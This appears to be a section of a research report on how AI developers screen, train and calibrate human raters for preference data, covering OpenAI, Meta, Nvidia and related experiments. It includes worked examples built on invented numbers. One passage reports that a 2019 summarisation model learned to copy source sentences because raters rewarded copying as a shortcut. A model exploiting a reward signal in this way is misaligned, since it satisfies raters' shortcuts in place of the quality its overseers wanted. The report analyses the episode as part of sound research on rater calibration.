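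Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, men and women were fairly balanced, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Without the same figures for rejected candidates, an outsider cannot tell how much of this mix came from the test and how much from the pool of people Upwork and Scale AI supplied.

### Meta's tests for Llama 2

Meta set stricter pass marks. For *Llama 2* (2023), candidates took four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and candidates needed 90% on its first part to continue. The second had 42 questions covering sensitive topics, answer ranking and answer writing. To pass, candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on the written ones.

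In another test, candidates answered 31 questions by grading single answers and ranking several. Members of Meta's team answered the questions first, and candidates passed if they agreed with the team's preferences on more than 26. Finally, candidates wrote answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts and needed an average score above 4.

Agreement on 27 of 31 questions is 87%, well above OpenAI's cutoff and above the rate at which researchers on the summary project agreed with one another. If Meta's staff disagreed on ordinary pairs about as often as those researchers did, the test questions would have to be unusually clear for many candidates to reach 87%.

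The two companies may also have rewarded opposite choices. Raters labeling OpenAI's training data put helpfulness first. Meta told people writing example answers to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. If each company's answer key followed its own priorities, the same candidate could have passed one test and failed the other.

### Courses, degrees and languages

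Nvidia taught candidates its standard before testing them on it (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer*, 2023). About 200 people in the United States, working through Scale AI, first completed preliminary assignments, including an English assessment. They then took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. Because the test came after the course, candidates could pass by learning Nvidia's definitions, whatever their own taste, whereas a test before any instruction favours people who already agree with the developer.

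For the later HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, Nvidia relied more on credentials. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for scientific tasks, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual tasks. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, and their locations varied with the requirements. Raters in the United States made up 57% on general tasks and 59% on scientific ones, but only 25% on code, where 20% were in India and 15% in Egypt. Some of this difference probably reflects where Scale AI finds programmers.

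The researchers credited strict recruitment with part of their high agreement, a kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalise large disagreements more heavily. But among the tasks handled by one vendor, kappa was 0.896 on general tasks, which had the lowest entry requirements, 0.894 on scientific tasks and 0.897 on code. The team also removed outlying judgements after labelling, which would raise kappa on every kind of task. These figures give little reason to think that a degree or work experience made raters agree more, though the tasks differed, and credentials may still make raters more accurate.

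Label Studio, a vendor of labelling tools, tells buyers of preference data to ask how raters were selected before looking at agreement scores. In its view, the usefulness of labels depends mainly on how well the rater fits the subject. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a Meta dataset on how native-like models sound in 47 language varieties, required local expertise. The researchers recruited native speakers from the regions where people speak each variety and screened more than 1,000 people with test items.

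In September 2025, xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, gave existing staff skills tests to help decide their future roles, then cut about 500 jobs, including most generalist "tutor" positions, according to The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs as it shifts from generalist to specialist AI*. Tutors sort and explain data for the model. The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) quotes the company's announcement that it would expand its specialist team tenfold, in fields including science, finance, medicine and safety.

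*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used 46 contractors with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded. The researchers wrote the questions and guidelines, but a separate team, behind an information barrier, recruited and dealt with the raters. This makes it harder for researchers to pick people who are likely to favour their method.

Published research often leaves out such details. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported the recruitment method for 90.4% of tasks and the annotators' expertise for 86.5%, but their language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for only 18.7%.

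### How a pass mark changes the pool

Suppose 60% of candidates share the developer's priorities and match its answer key 80% of the time. The other 40% weigh things differently and match it 65% of the time. The test has 20 questions and a pass mark of 15. If p is the chance of matching the key on each question, and the questions are independent, then

P(pass) = the sum, for k from 15 to 20, of C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

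where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. This gives 80% for like-minded candidates and 25% for the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 482 of the 600 like-minded ones pass and 98 of the other 400. The hired pool is therefore 83% like-minded, although the developer never asked anyone about their values.

| Pass mark | Like-minded candidates who pass | Other candidates who pass | Hired pool, like-minded to other |
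|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 97% | 60% | 71% to 29% |
| 15 of 20 | 80% | 25% | 83% to 17% |
| 17 of 20 | 41% | 4% | 93% to 7% |
| 27 of 31 | 23% | 0.6% | 98% to 2% |

The last row applies Meta's pass mark to the same invented match rates, so it does not estimate who passed Meta's test.

Changing the rater pool can change the model, even with the same guidelines. Suppose 60% of like-minded people and 30% of the others prefer A, the answer with the caveat. A would win 48% of comparisons if all the candidates rated, but 55% if only those hired did. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal trained model would give A 31% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.

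The rejected candidates may be no worse at rating. Suppose ten of the 20 questions have clear answers, which both groups get right 90% of the time. The other ten depend on priorities, and like-minded candidates match the key on 70% of them while the others match it on 40%. The overall match rates are still 80% and 65%, and the hired pool is 86% like-minded. If the developer scored only the clear questions, both groups would pass equally often and the pool would stay 60% like-minded.

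A score alone cannot separate careful raters who disagree with the expert from careless ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a theoretical study of how to judge raters against an expert, shows that if an employer records only whether each label agrees with the expert's, the best rule in its model is a threshold on average agreement. It also shows that differences in raters' preferences make their quality intrinsically hard to judge. A pass mark may therefore be the best way to use a score and still turn away careful people who disagree.

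Developers can learn more by asking candidates to explain their answers. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, candidates had to reach a match of 0.7 with reference answers. When a candidate's score differed from the reference, a supervisor for that subject read the candidate's comments to judge how serious the difference was. A supervisor could use such comments to tell the pharmacist who had a reason for choosing B from the candidate who skimmed, though the judgment would also depend on the supervisor's own priorities.

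Another option is to test knowledge and judgement separately. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, used one ten-question test on whether science questions were sound and another on whether a tutoring conversation carried a particular risk. Of 33 crowd workers who took a simplified risk test, 24 passed. Short tests are error-prone, however. With a pass mark of 8 out of 10, a candidate who would match the answer key 80% of the time in the long run fails about one time in three.

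Pass rates alone are weak evidence about candidates' values. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark on social norms, asked candidates to identify the best action in a scene, and 33% of 350 people passed. The screening also tested whether candidates could follow instructions, understand terms and write suitable justifications, so many who failed may have had ordinary views about the norms.

### InstructGPT's unscreened raters

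OpenAI's second group of raters took no screening test and contributed no training data. If screening selects like-minded people, screened raters should agree with one another more often than unscreened ones. In the invented example of 20 two-option questions, two random candidates would agree 62% of the time and two hired raters 65%.

Screened raters agreed with one another less often than unscreened ones (72.6% against 77.3%), a gap larger than the stated margins of 1.5 and 1.3 points. Ouyang and colleagues did not explain it. The self-assessment may have brought in people with more varied knowledge. Screened raters may also have noticed more in each answer to disagree about, while unscreened raters relied on an obvious cue such as length. Or the two groups may have judged different material. The figures are evidence against the view that testing candidates for agreement with researchers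 makes a team more uniform.

A harder test did not lead to closer agreement in *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) either. People in that project identified emotions in recorded speech. In one pilot, only 23.5% passed the entry test, so the researchers removed some comparative questions. The pass rate then rose to 55.9% and agreement rose modestly, but accuracy at recognising emotions fell slightly.

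OpenAI also found that unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as screened raters did, and that they rated every InstructGPT model far above GPT-3. This is good evidence that the overall improvement did not depend on the tastes of the people who passed the test.

OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Because the two models were so far apart, agreement between raters is only weak evidence that they have the same priorities. People who disagree about whether an answer needs caveats can still agree that an answer which ignores the question is worse.

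An unscreened group also includes people who would have passed the test. In the invented example, 60% of the group would still be like-minded, and its choices on the medicines question would differ from the hired pool's by only seven percentage points. Averaging the preference rate over many prompts could easily hide a difference that small. Giving the same close pairs to candidates who failed the test would have shown more.

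OpenAI divided its own team of raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unfamiliar raters' choices almost as well as those of the raters they had learned from. But all the raters had passed the same selection process, so the result doesn't show how well the models would predict the choices of people who hadn't.

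## What happens in training and calibration sessions?

A qualification test covers at most a few dozen questions, but a rater who passes may go on to judge thousands of comparisons that nobody else looks at. Developers use training and calibration to keep those judgements close to a standard.

The fullest public account of these sessions is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which describes OpenAI's project on summarising Reddit posts, a predecessor of InstructGPT. The researchers wanted a model whose summaries were as good as possible by their own judgement, but they did not have time to make enough comparisons themselves, so they hired raters. Calibration therefore meant getting the raters to judge summaries as the researchers would.

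### OpenAI's procedure in 2020

The researchers first compared many pairs of summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group.

The instructions list six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They give no firm rules for trading one quality off against another, which raters would learn to do "through practice and feedback on our website". An outsider can tell from the document that essence usually outweighs accuracy, but not by how much, because the researchers taught that in training.

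New raters came from Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They began with paid practice on a shared set of comparisons. After some comparisons, the website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The explanation was probably the most useful part of this feedback, because raters could apply it to other posts. Without it, they could not tell whether the researchers had preferred a summary for its accuracy or its length.

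The team kept only raters who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers, so the practice was also a qualification test. It paid raters by the hour rather than by the comparison, which gave them less reason to rush.

In the main work, raters read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

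Most comparisons went to only one rater, but 10% to 20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool. The researchers used the pool to measure how often raters agreed, and showed raters the cases where they had disagreed. They also occasionally labelled items themselves and measured how often each rater gave the same label.

Raters could ask questions and discuss hard comparisons in a shared chat room. The researchers held office hours and sometimes went through disagreements with a rater on a video call. They kept good raters for the whole project and dismissed the weakest. However, leaving out the labels of raters with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons, and raters spent thousands of hours on the training set.

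If this team had worked on the question about the two medicines, a rater who chose B, the answer without the caveat, might have learned that the researchers chose A. The researchers may have done so because B leaves out something true and important that the rater had overlooked, or because they prefer caution to brevity. In both cases the rater would probably choose differently next time, and the record would look the same.

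### How closely did the raters agree with the researchers?

On a set of comparisons between summaries from one model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Raters could also really agree with researchers more often than researchers agree with each other. Suppose the researchers share a common view and each independently departs from it on 16% of comparisons. Two of them would then agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. A rater who departed from the common view on only 10% would agree with a researcher 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 77% of the time. A rater corrected by several researchers might apply their common view more consistently than any one of them does.

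The 77% figure partly reflects easier comparisons. Across the reward model's training data, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. Agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest.

None of these figures isolates the effect of training. The team removed people who disagreed with it during practice and dismissed more later, and it did not publish the same raters' agreement rate before they received feedback. A project that selected raters just as strictly but gave them no feedback might have reached a similar agreement rate.

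The researchers' agreement with each other varied even more, from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest and about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Increasing agreement from 73% to 95% raises kappa from 0.46 to 0.90.

So the researchers could resolve most of their disagreements by talking about them. Perhaps one pointed out a detail the other had missed, or gave way on a matter of taste. The 95% applies only to the pairs they discussed. Raters spend nearly all their time on pairs nobody has discussed, and the researchers themselves agreed much less on those.

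If the practice comparisons were of ordinary difficulty, a different researcher would have chosen the other summary in about 27% of them. So unless the team used only pairs it had discussed, some of the corrections taught raters one researcher's preference as if it were the project's standard.

### Checking for drift

Raters can agree with one another every week even as their criteria all change in the same way. Stiennon and colleagues worried about "labeler drift", a gradual shift in raters' criteria as new people joined and existing raters gained experience.

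To check whether raters' judgments changed over time, the team had them compare summaries from its supervised baseline with summaries written by the post's author in most batches. The baseline was a model trained on human-written summaries, without reinforcement learning. The quality of these summaries stayed the same from batch to batch, so if raters preferred the baseline's 45% of the time in one batch and 55% in a later one, the raters must have changed. The team found that the rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

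This check can detect drift that measuring agreement with researchers would miss. If raters and researchers drifted together, their agreement rate would stay the same, but the preference for the baseline could still change.

This check can miss other changes. If raters started to care more about accuracy and less about style, the two effects could cancel out. The same could happen if half the raters shifted one way and half shifted the other. The researchers also trained several versions of the supervised baseline during the project, and the check works only between batches that used the same version.

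Small shifts are also hard to see. If each batch had 500 such comparisons (an invented number), a change of up to about six percentage points between two batches, such as from 47% to 53%, could be noise. On an evenly balanced pair, with a penalty weight of 0.1, that change would raise the favoured answer's share of the ideal model's output from 23% to 77%.

The team had reason to base the check on comparisons rather than scores. In an earlier OpenAI project, raters at first scored text from 1 to 10, but their scores drifted as the model changed and they adjusted to its new output.

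### What went wrong in 2019

That earlier project also trained models to summarise, but its researchers had much less contact with the raters. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues sent Scale AI short instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Under the instructions for Reddit posts, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A summary was bad if it included information that wasn't in the post.

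Scale AI taught the task to a few trusted raters and had them label many items. When several of them agreed on an item, Scale AI made it a gold question, meaning one with an expected answer, and mixed it into its freelancers' work. Freelancers who did badly on these questions lost the work. The researchers only occasionally added their own labels as a small extra check, so most freelancers learned the trusted raters' standard.

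Afterwards, two of the researchers labelled 100 items that five raters had already judged. The raters chose the best of four summaries, so chance agreement was 25%, compared with 50% in the 2020 project. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, makes the two projects' results roughly comparable if raters chose every option equally often.

| Project and material | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Kappa |
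|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | Two raters | 46% | 0.28 |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | A researcher and a rater | 38% | 0.17 |
| 2020, summaries from one model | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2020, summaries from one model | A researcher and a rater | 77% | 0.54 |
| 2020, training data | Two raters | 72% | 0.44 |
| 2020, training data | A researcher and a rater | 73% | 0.46 |

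In the main text of the 2019 paper, the 46% is given as agreement between researchers and raters, but in the more detailed appendix it is agreement between pairs of raters, as in the table.

Researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, which suggests that the task did not become much easier. But researchers and raters agreed far more in 2020. Part of that increase may come from the 2020 count, which left out comparisons where either person had no preference.

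In 2019, raters also agreed with one another more than they agreed with the researchers, as one would expect if the raters shared a standard of their own. But the margins of error are wide, at 2 points for pairs of raters and 5 for researcher-rater pairs. The pattern also did not appear on another task in the same project, choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story, where two raters agreed 38% of the time and a researcher and a rater agreed 44% of the time. Scale AI's gold questions would not have revealed a shared standard for summaries, because those questions came from agreement among raters.

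The resulting model mostly copied from the source text, using whole sentences from it 71% of the time when it summarised Reddit posts and 98% of the time with news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations for the copying. First, copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and they had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. They found only supported statements in 26 of the 30 Reddit summaries they checked from the copying model, and in 29 of the 30 news summaries. Second, raters can check for copying very quickly, so some may have used it as a shortcut instead of judging the quality the researchers had in mind.

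They said they had failed to notice because of the pace of the work. The model was learning while raters worked, so labels had to come back fast. By the time Scale AI identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

The 2020 team said much the same about its predecessor, whose summaries the raters considered good but the researchers considered fairly poor. The team switched to sending comparisons in large batches and retraining the model between them, which left time to check the labels. It also kept in close contact with the raters through the instructions, feedback and conversations described above.

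How raters judged simple extracts suggests that these changes worked. In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 simple extracts from Reddit posts did poorly with them. The comparison is imperfect because the later team used only posts with human summaries of a certain length and left out forums that a general reader would find hard to follow.

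The 2020 model's summaries are weaker evidence for the effect of rater training, because the team also changed the starting model. They began reinforcement learning from a model that had already learned to summarise from human examples. When Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019, with labels from the same vendor, their model copied only 6% of its sentences whole from Reddit posts.

With news articles, the researchers learned from the raters. In 2020, raters again preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary. This could have been the same shortcut as in 2019, so the team looked at a sample of 143 cases. In 20 of them, raters had scored the extract at least three points higher than the human-written summary on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information not in the article.

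The researchers decided that the raters' judgements were reasonable and the human-written summaries were flawed. Some choices that looked like errors in 2019 may also have been sound. A procedure that only corrected raters towards the researchers' answers would have taught them to abandon these sound judgements.

### Pilots and meetings in newer projects

Calibration can also change the instructions. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of how well reward models judge answers about images. They hired experts through Surge AI at $250 an hour. For general questions, three experts marked each of two answers as correct or incorrect and then said which was better.

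In pilots, the experts disagreed too often. Some marked answers down over details they could not determine from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. Under the new instructions, a caption consisting only of "this is a photo of a person" counted as inadequate, although nothing in it was false.

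After the revisions, all three experts agreed on whether an answer was correct 75% of the time, up from 61%. With three people and two options, a vote that is not unanimous must be two to one, and then one of the three possible pairs agrees. The unanimity rate u therefore gives the agreement rate between two experts:

agreement = u + (1 − u) / 3

By this formula, agreement rose from 74% to 83%. The share of cases without disagreement about which answer was better rose from 63% to 75%.

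These are some of the few published figures from before and after a revision. Part of the improvement probably came from asking the experts to overlook things, since two people who disagree about a puddle will agree once the puddle no longer counts. The figures therefore don't show that the experts noticed more. Overlooking small faults makes sense for a benchmark, which needs items with defensible answers. In preference data it would be a drawback, because a reward model cannot learn about small faults if raters have stopped marking them.

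In other projects the instructions stay the same and raters agree on how to read them. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared AI systems that grade voice assistants with human raters. Three raters separately scored the same five conversations on eight dimensions. They then discussed their disagreements with a moderator and agreed on how to interpret the ambiguous parts of the rubric. The researchers did not change the rubric's wording, and they kept only informal notes of what the raters had agreed. The raters then used those interpretations to score 209 recordings.

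*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a similar session for graduate students who compared insights drawn from charts. All the raters reviewed a pilot sequence together and aligned their criteria for scoring and for choosing between pairs.

Meetings like these take little effort and are probably effective, but they leave part of the standard unwritten, so new raters given the same rubric could score differently. In a group of three, one confident rater could also set the interpretation for everyone.

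### One scale at two vendors

In Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, Scale AI's raters gave stronger verdicts than Translated's. Wang and colleagues suggested the vendor's training and easier multilingual prompts as possible causes.

Vendors can train raters differently and still follow Nvidia's guidelines. The guidelines tie the strength of a preference to the difference between the two answers' helpfulness scores: up to one point for "slightly better", one to two points for "better", and two or more for "much better". A one-point difference fits both "slightly better" and "better", so one vendor could teach its raters to choose the first and another vendor the second.

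The prompts differed too. The multilingual ones came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when users may have made simpler requests. The general and scientific prompts came from a newer collection.

The dataset's coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, but the verdicts on them look like Scale AI's other verdicts, which counts against the idea that older prompts produce weak preferences. Code may be a special case, though, because often one answer works and the other does not. An earlier Nvidia dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, gives the idea some support. It used ShareGPT prompts without code or other languages, and its verdicts peak near a tie, as the multilingual ones do. Giving the same pairs to both vendors would show whether the prompts explain the weak preferences.

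Nvidia's processing may also have exaggerated the difference. For each pair, the team averaged the three verdicts that agreed most and rounded the result, but discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Suppose that only three raters judge a pair and they split two to one over which response is better. If they all say "slightly better", scored as 1 or −1, the average rounds to zero and the pair is kept as a tie. If they all say "better", scored as 2 or −2, the verdicts are four points apart and the pair is discarded. The same split therefore adds a tie to the data from a vendor whose raters hedge, but removes a pair from the data of a vendor whose raters don't. Neither pair helps to train Nvidia's reward models, which did not use ties.

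The strength of a verdict carries some information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test on the same data that set aside one rater's verdict and compared it with the others. When the others all favoured the same answer, the remaining rater was more likely to favour it too the stronger their verdicts were. The researchers caution that this does not mean the steps on the scale are equal in size or that strength measures confidence. Raters from only one vendor judged each pair, so the test also cannot show whether "better" meant the same thing at Scale AI and Translated.

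OpenAI's 2020 team worked out, for each rater, how high a confidence rating had to be before the rater's choices could be expected to match the researchers' 80% of the time. A cautious rater and a bold one could therefore have different cutoffs. The method requires labels from researchers and measures confidence by agreement with them.

### Does calibration remove mistakes or differences in values?

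Correcting a rater who missed the caveat in A removes a mistake, but if a pharmacist had a reason to choose B, correcting them replaces their priorities with the developer's. Replacing a rater's priorities is appropriate under prescriptive guidelines but not under descriptive ones.

Some training deals only with mistakes. In the Community Alignment project, which collected raters' own views, Zhang and colleagues let raters ask questions about the task during training. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* looked for circular rankings, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and sent them back to the rater to redo. A developer can do this without telling the rater which answer should win.

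Telling raters what the researchers chose can remove both mistakes and differences in preference, and the overall agreement rate does not distinguish the two. Suppose that half of a rater's items depend on a fact, such as whether an answer describes a drug interaction correctly, and the other half are trade-offs like A against B. On 20% of all items, raters pick the opposite of what they would choose with care. On the trade-offs, 60% of raters prefer A.

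Calibration could make raters more careful, so that they make mistakes on only 8% of items but keep their own priorities. It could instead lead them all to adopt the researchers' preference for A, while they make mistakes as often as before.

| | Correct on facts | Choose A on trade-offs | Agreement on facts | Agreement on trade-offs | Agreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 80% | 56% | 68% | 51% | 59% |
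| After, with fewer mistakes | 92% | 58% | 85% | 51% | 68% |
| After, with shared priorities | 80% | 80% | 68% | 68% | 68% |

Overall agreement rises from 59% to 68% in both versions. If calibration mainly removes mistakes, raters should become more accurate on factual items and stay divided on the trade-offs, and their data would be nearly the same whoever trained them. If it mainly removes differences in values, factual accuracy should hardly change, while choices on the trade-offs should move towards whatever the researchers prefer. If the researchers had preferred B, the 80% in the last row would be 20%, and a model trained on those choices would learn the opposite preference.

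Training that improves raters' knowledge can also change their priorities, sometimes for good reasons. For example, a rater who learns how often patients misread a short answer may come to value caveats. To tell the two effects apart, a developer would need factual items with answers from an independent source, a separate set of items that involve trade-offs, and a randomised experiment in which only some raters get the training.

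OpenAI's 2020 figures combine all kinds of comparison, so they are consistent with either version. Yasunaga and colleagues reported correctness and preference separately, and agreement among the experts rose on both. Their study did not measure whether the experts were right.

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers discuss their disagreements on two text-classification tasks, one objective and one subjective. Discussion could make answers more accurate, but whether the workers settled a case depended partly on how far apart they had started and on why they disagreed.

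One of OpenAI's published examples shows raters disagreeing over a trade-off even after calibration. The writer of a Reddit post is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without a mother and is having trouble choosing a bridal party. The first summary mentions both problems but adds that the writer has doubts about trying on dresses, which the post doesn't quite state. The second is accurate but covers only the fear of crying and offending the future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. The researchers picked this case out of ten to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't indicate how common such splits were. It does show that trained raters could still weigh the two differently, even with instructions that put essence above accuracy.

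Stiennon and colleagues thought deciding what makes a good summary was fairly straightforward, but they wrote that researchers' labels were probably not the right standard for tasks where people might disagree about how a model should behave. They recommended that people from the groups affected by the technology help define good behaviour and work as raters.

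## Does changing instructions or training change the learned reward?

OpenAI's raters agreed with its researchers far more in 2020 than in 2019, but OpenAI had changed several things between those years. To show that instructions or training made the difference, researchers have to randomly assign raters to different versions of them and keep everything else the same.

A few research groups have run experiments that change raters' instructions or training. Some count how the labels change, some train a reward model on each set of labels, and some train a finished language model. The reward model may not learn a change that appears in the labels.

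### A delivery game with a known reward

The most complete experiments are in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Raters compared routes in a simple computer game instead of answers from a language model. In the game, a vehicle crosses a grid of streets to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. An ordinary move loses one point and a move over brick loses two. A coin adds one point, and a roadblock takes one away.

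The researchers taught these values to every rater, so they knew the correct reward, which nobody knows for a chatbot. They gave the learning algorithm only the raters' choices and could then check any reward it learned against the correct one.

Raters looked at two short paths, usually of three moves each, and said which was better. They could sensibly decide in at least two ways. One is to prefer the path with the higher partial return, which is the number of points scored along it. The other is to prefer the path with the lower regret, which is how much the path gives up compared with the best possible play:

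regret = best possible total from the start − (points scored on the path + best possible points from where the path ends)

Suppose the destination is four moves away. Path 1 makes three ordinary moves straight towards it and scores −3. The next move will earn 50, so the best possible total is 47. Path 2 detours over three coins, which offset the points lost by moving, and scores 0. But it ends five moves from the destination. The first four of those moves will lose a point each and the last will earn 50, so its best possible total is 46.

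| | Points scored on the path | Best possible points afterwards | Best possible total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1, straight ahead | −3 | 50 | 47 | 0 |
| Path 2, detour for coins | 0 | 46 | 46 | 1 |

A rater who judges by partial return chooses Path 2, while one who judges by regret chooses Path 1. The logistic formula that turns score gaps into probabilities gives Path 2 a 95% chance of being chosen under partial return and Path 1 a 73% chance under regret.

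Most RLHF algorithms assume raters choose based on partial return. If raters choose based on regret instead, the algorithm will misinterpret their choices. Other researchers have tried to fix this by changing the algorithm's assumption, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how raters choose.

They note that the two rules largely coincide when a language model gives a single answer, because there is only one decision to judge. The experiments can therefore show whether raters will adopt a standard they have learned and whether the learned reward improves as a result, but not how large the effect would be for a chatbot.

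### Showing, teaching and rewording

The researchers tried three interventions, each with randomly assigned groups and a control group.

One group of raters saw each path's partial return on the screen, and another saw its regret. The researchers did not tell raters to use these numbers. Developers couldn't show these numbers in practice, because they are calculated from the same reward that developers would be trying to learn from the raters' choices.

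In training, raters learned to calculate one of the two quantities. They judged six practice pairs without guidance, studied a worked example, and then judged two more sets of six with feedback on every choice. Before the last set, the researchers also told raters what not to base their choices on. For example, they told the partial-return group to ignore what the van might score later. Each rater then judged 50 pairs without feedback.

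The trained groups also saw a different question. The partial-return group was asked which path had "the highest score so far", while the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the training and the new question.

**Rewording.** The researchers changed only the question. To encourage partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

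They then counted how many of a group's choices each rule predicted correctly. To test the learned rewards, they divided the choices into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward from each, and worked out how a vehicle would drive to maximise it. They called the driving near-optimal if its performance was more than 90% of the way from random to perfect.

| Intervention | Target rule | Choices matching the rule, control group | Choices matching the rule, after the intervention | Learned reward, compared with control |
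|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Rewording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
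| Rewording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

Training moved raters' choices towards the rule they had learned, but it improved the learned reward only when that rule was regret. This result contradicts the paper's conclusion that all the training interventions produced better rewards.

### Why a well-taught rule produced a worse reward

The problem came from the pairs shown to the raters who learned partial return, not from the raters themselves. The pairs lacked information the algorithm needed.

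Suppose the algorithm overestimates the value of every move by two points, so an ordinary move is worth +1 instead of −1. The totals for two three-move paths both rise by six points, so the difference between them stays the same and the mistaken reward predicts every choice as well as the correct one. But a vehicle that earns a point for each move does best by driving around forever instead of making the delivery.

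Only pairs in which one path ends early can reveal the mistake. The error adds four points to a path that reaches the destination in two moves and six points to a three-move path, so it shifts the gap between their scores by two points. In this experiment the researchers mostly used randomly generated paths, as a developer might, and a path ended early in only 72 of the 500 pairs.

To test this explanation, they added 50 pairs in which one path reached the destination early, and calculated the labels from the true reward. The rewards learned under partial return then led to near-optimal driving more often for every group, so the lack of such pairs explains at least part of the failure. The same limit should apply to language models, since a guideline about drug safety can't teach a reward model much if raters never see answers about drugs.

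This also weakens one of the results from showing raters the quantity. In that experiment the researchers deliberately collected extra pairs in which a path ended early, but fewer from the control group. Such pairs made up 21% of the control group's data and 46% of the data from raters who saw partial returns. The researchers cut the datasets to the same size but did not equalise this mix, so part of the improvement in the learned reward could come from the mix of pairs rather than from showing raters the partial returns.

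### Did training change what raters wanted?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change only how people turn their underlying reward into choices, not the reward itself. The game's design almost guarantees this, because a coin is worth one point regardless of the rater's own preferences.

Even so, training got some raters to apply a rule they only partly accepted, rather than just helping them express their own views. After the experiment, the researchers asked raters how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. Regret also predicted the control group's choices much better than partial return did.

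A developer with prescriptive guidelines wants this. But a chatbot's answers have no fixed point values, so it is harder to distinguish a change in how raters choose from a change in what they value.

### Carrying a rule into a new game

A developer can't train raters on every subject they will meet, so it matters whether a rule carries over to new subjects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained another set of raters on the delivery game, then had them judge paths in a space game with asteroid fields and different point values.

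Raters who had learned partial return used it in the new game, where it predicted 86.3% of their choices. Those who had learned regret chose no differently from the control group. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret takes more work to calculate and the raters then had to learn a second game. The regret group reported more difficulty focusing and rated their ability to calculate the quantity they had learned at 4.6 out of 7, versus 6.0 for the partial-return group.

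The evidence for fatigue is fairly weak. On a scale where 1 means focusing was very easy and 7 very difficult, the regret group averaged 2.4, so most can't have found focusing very hard. The researchers also point out that the control group's choices already fitted regret well, which left less to improve. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation, but they have not tested this.

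In the space game, the learned reward improved for both rules, even though regret training had not moved the choices towards regret. The researchers judged these improvements by comparing curves and did not test them statistically, so some may be due to chance.

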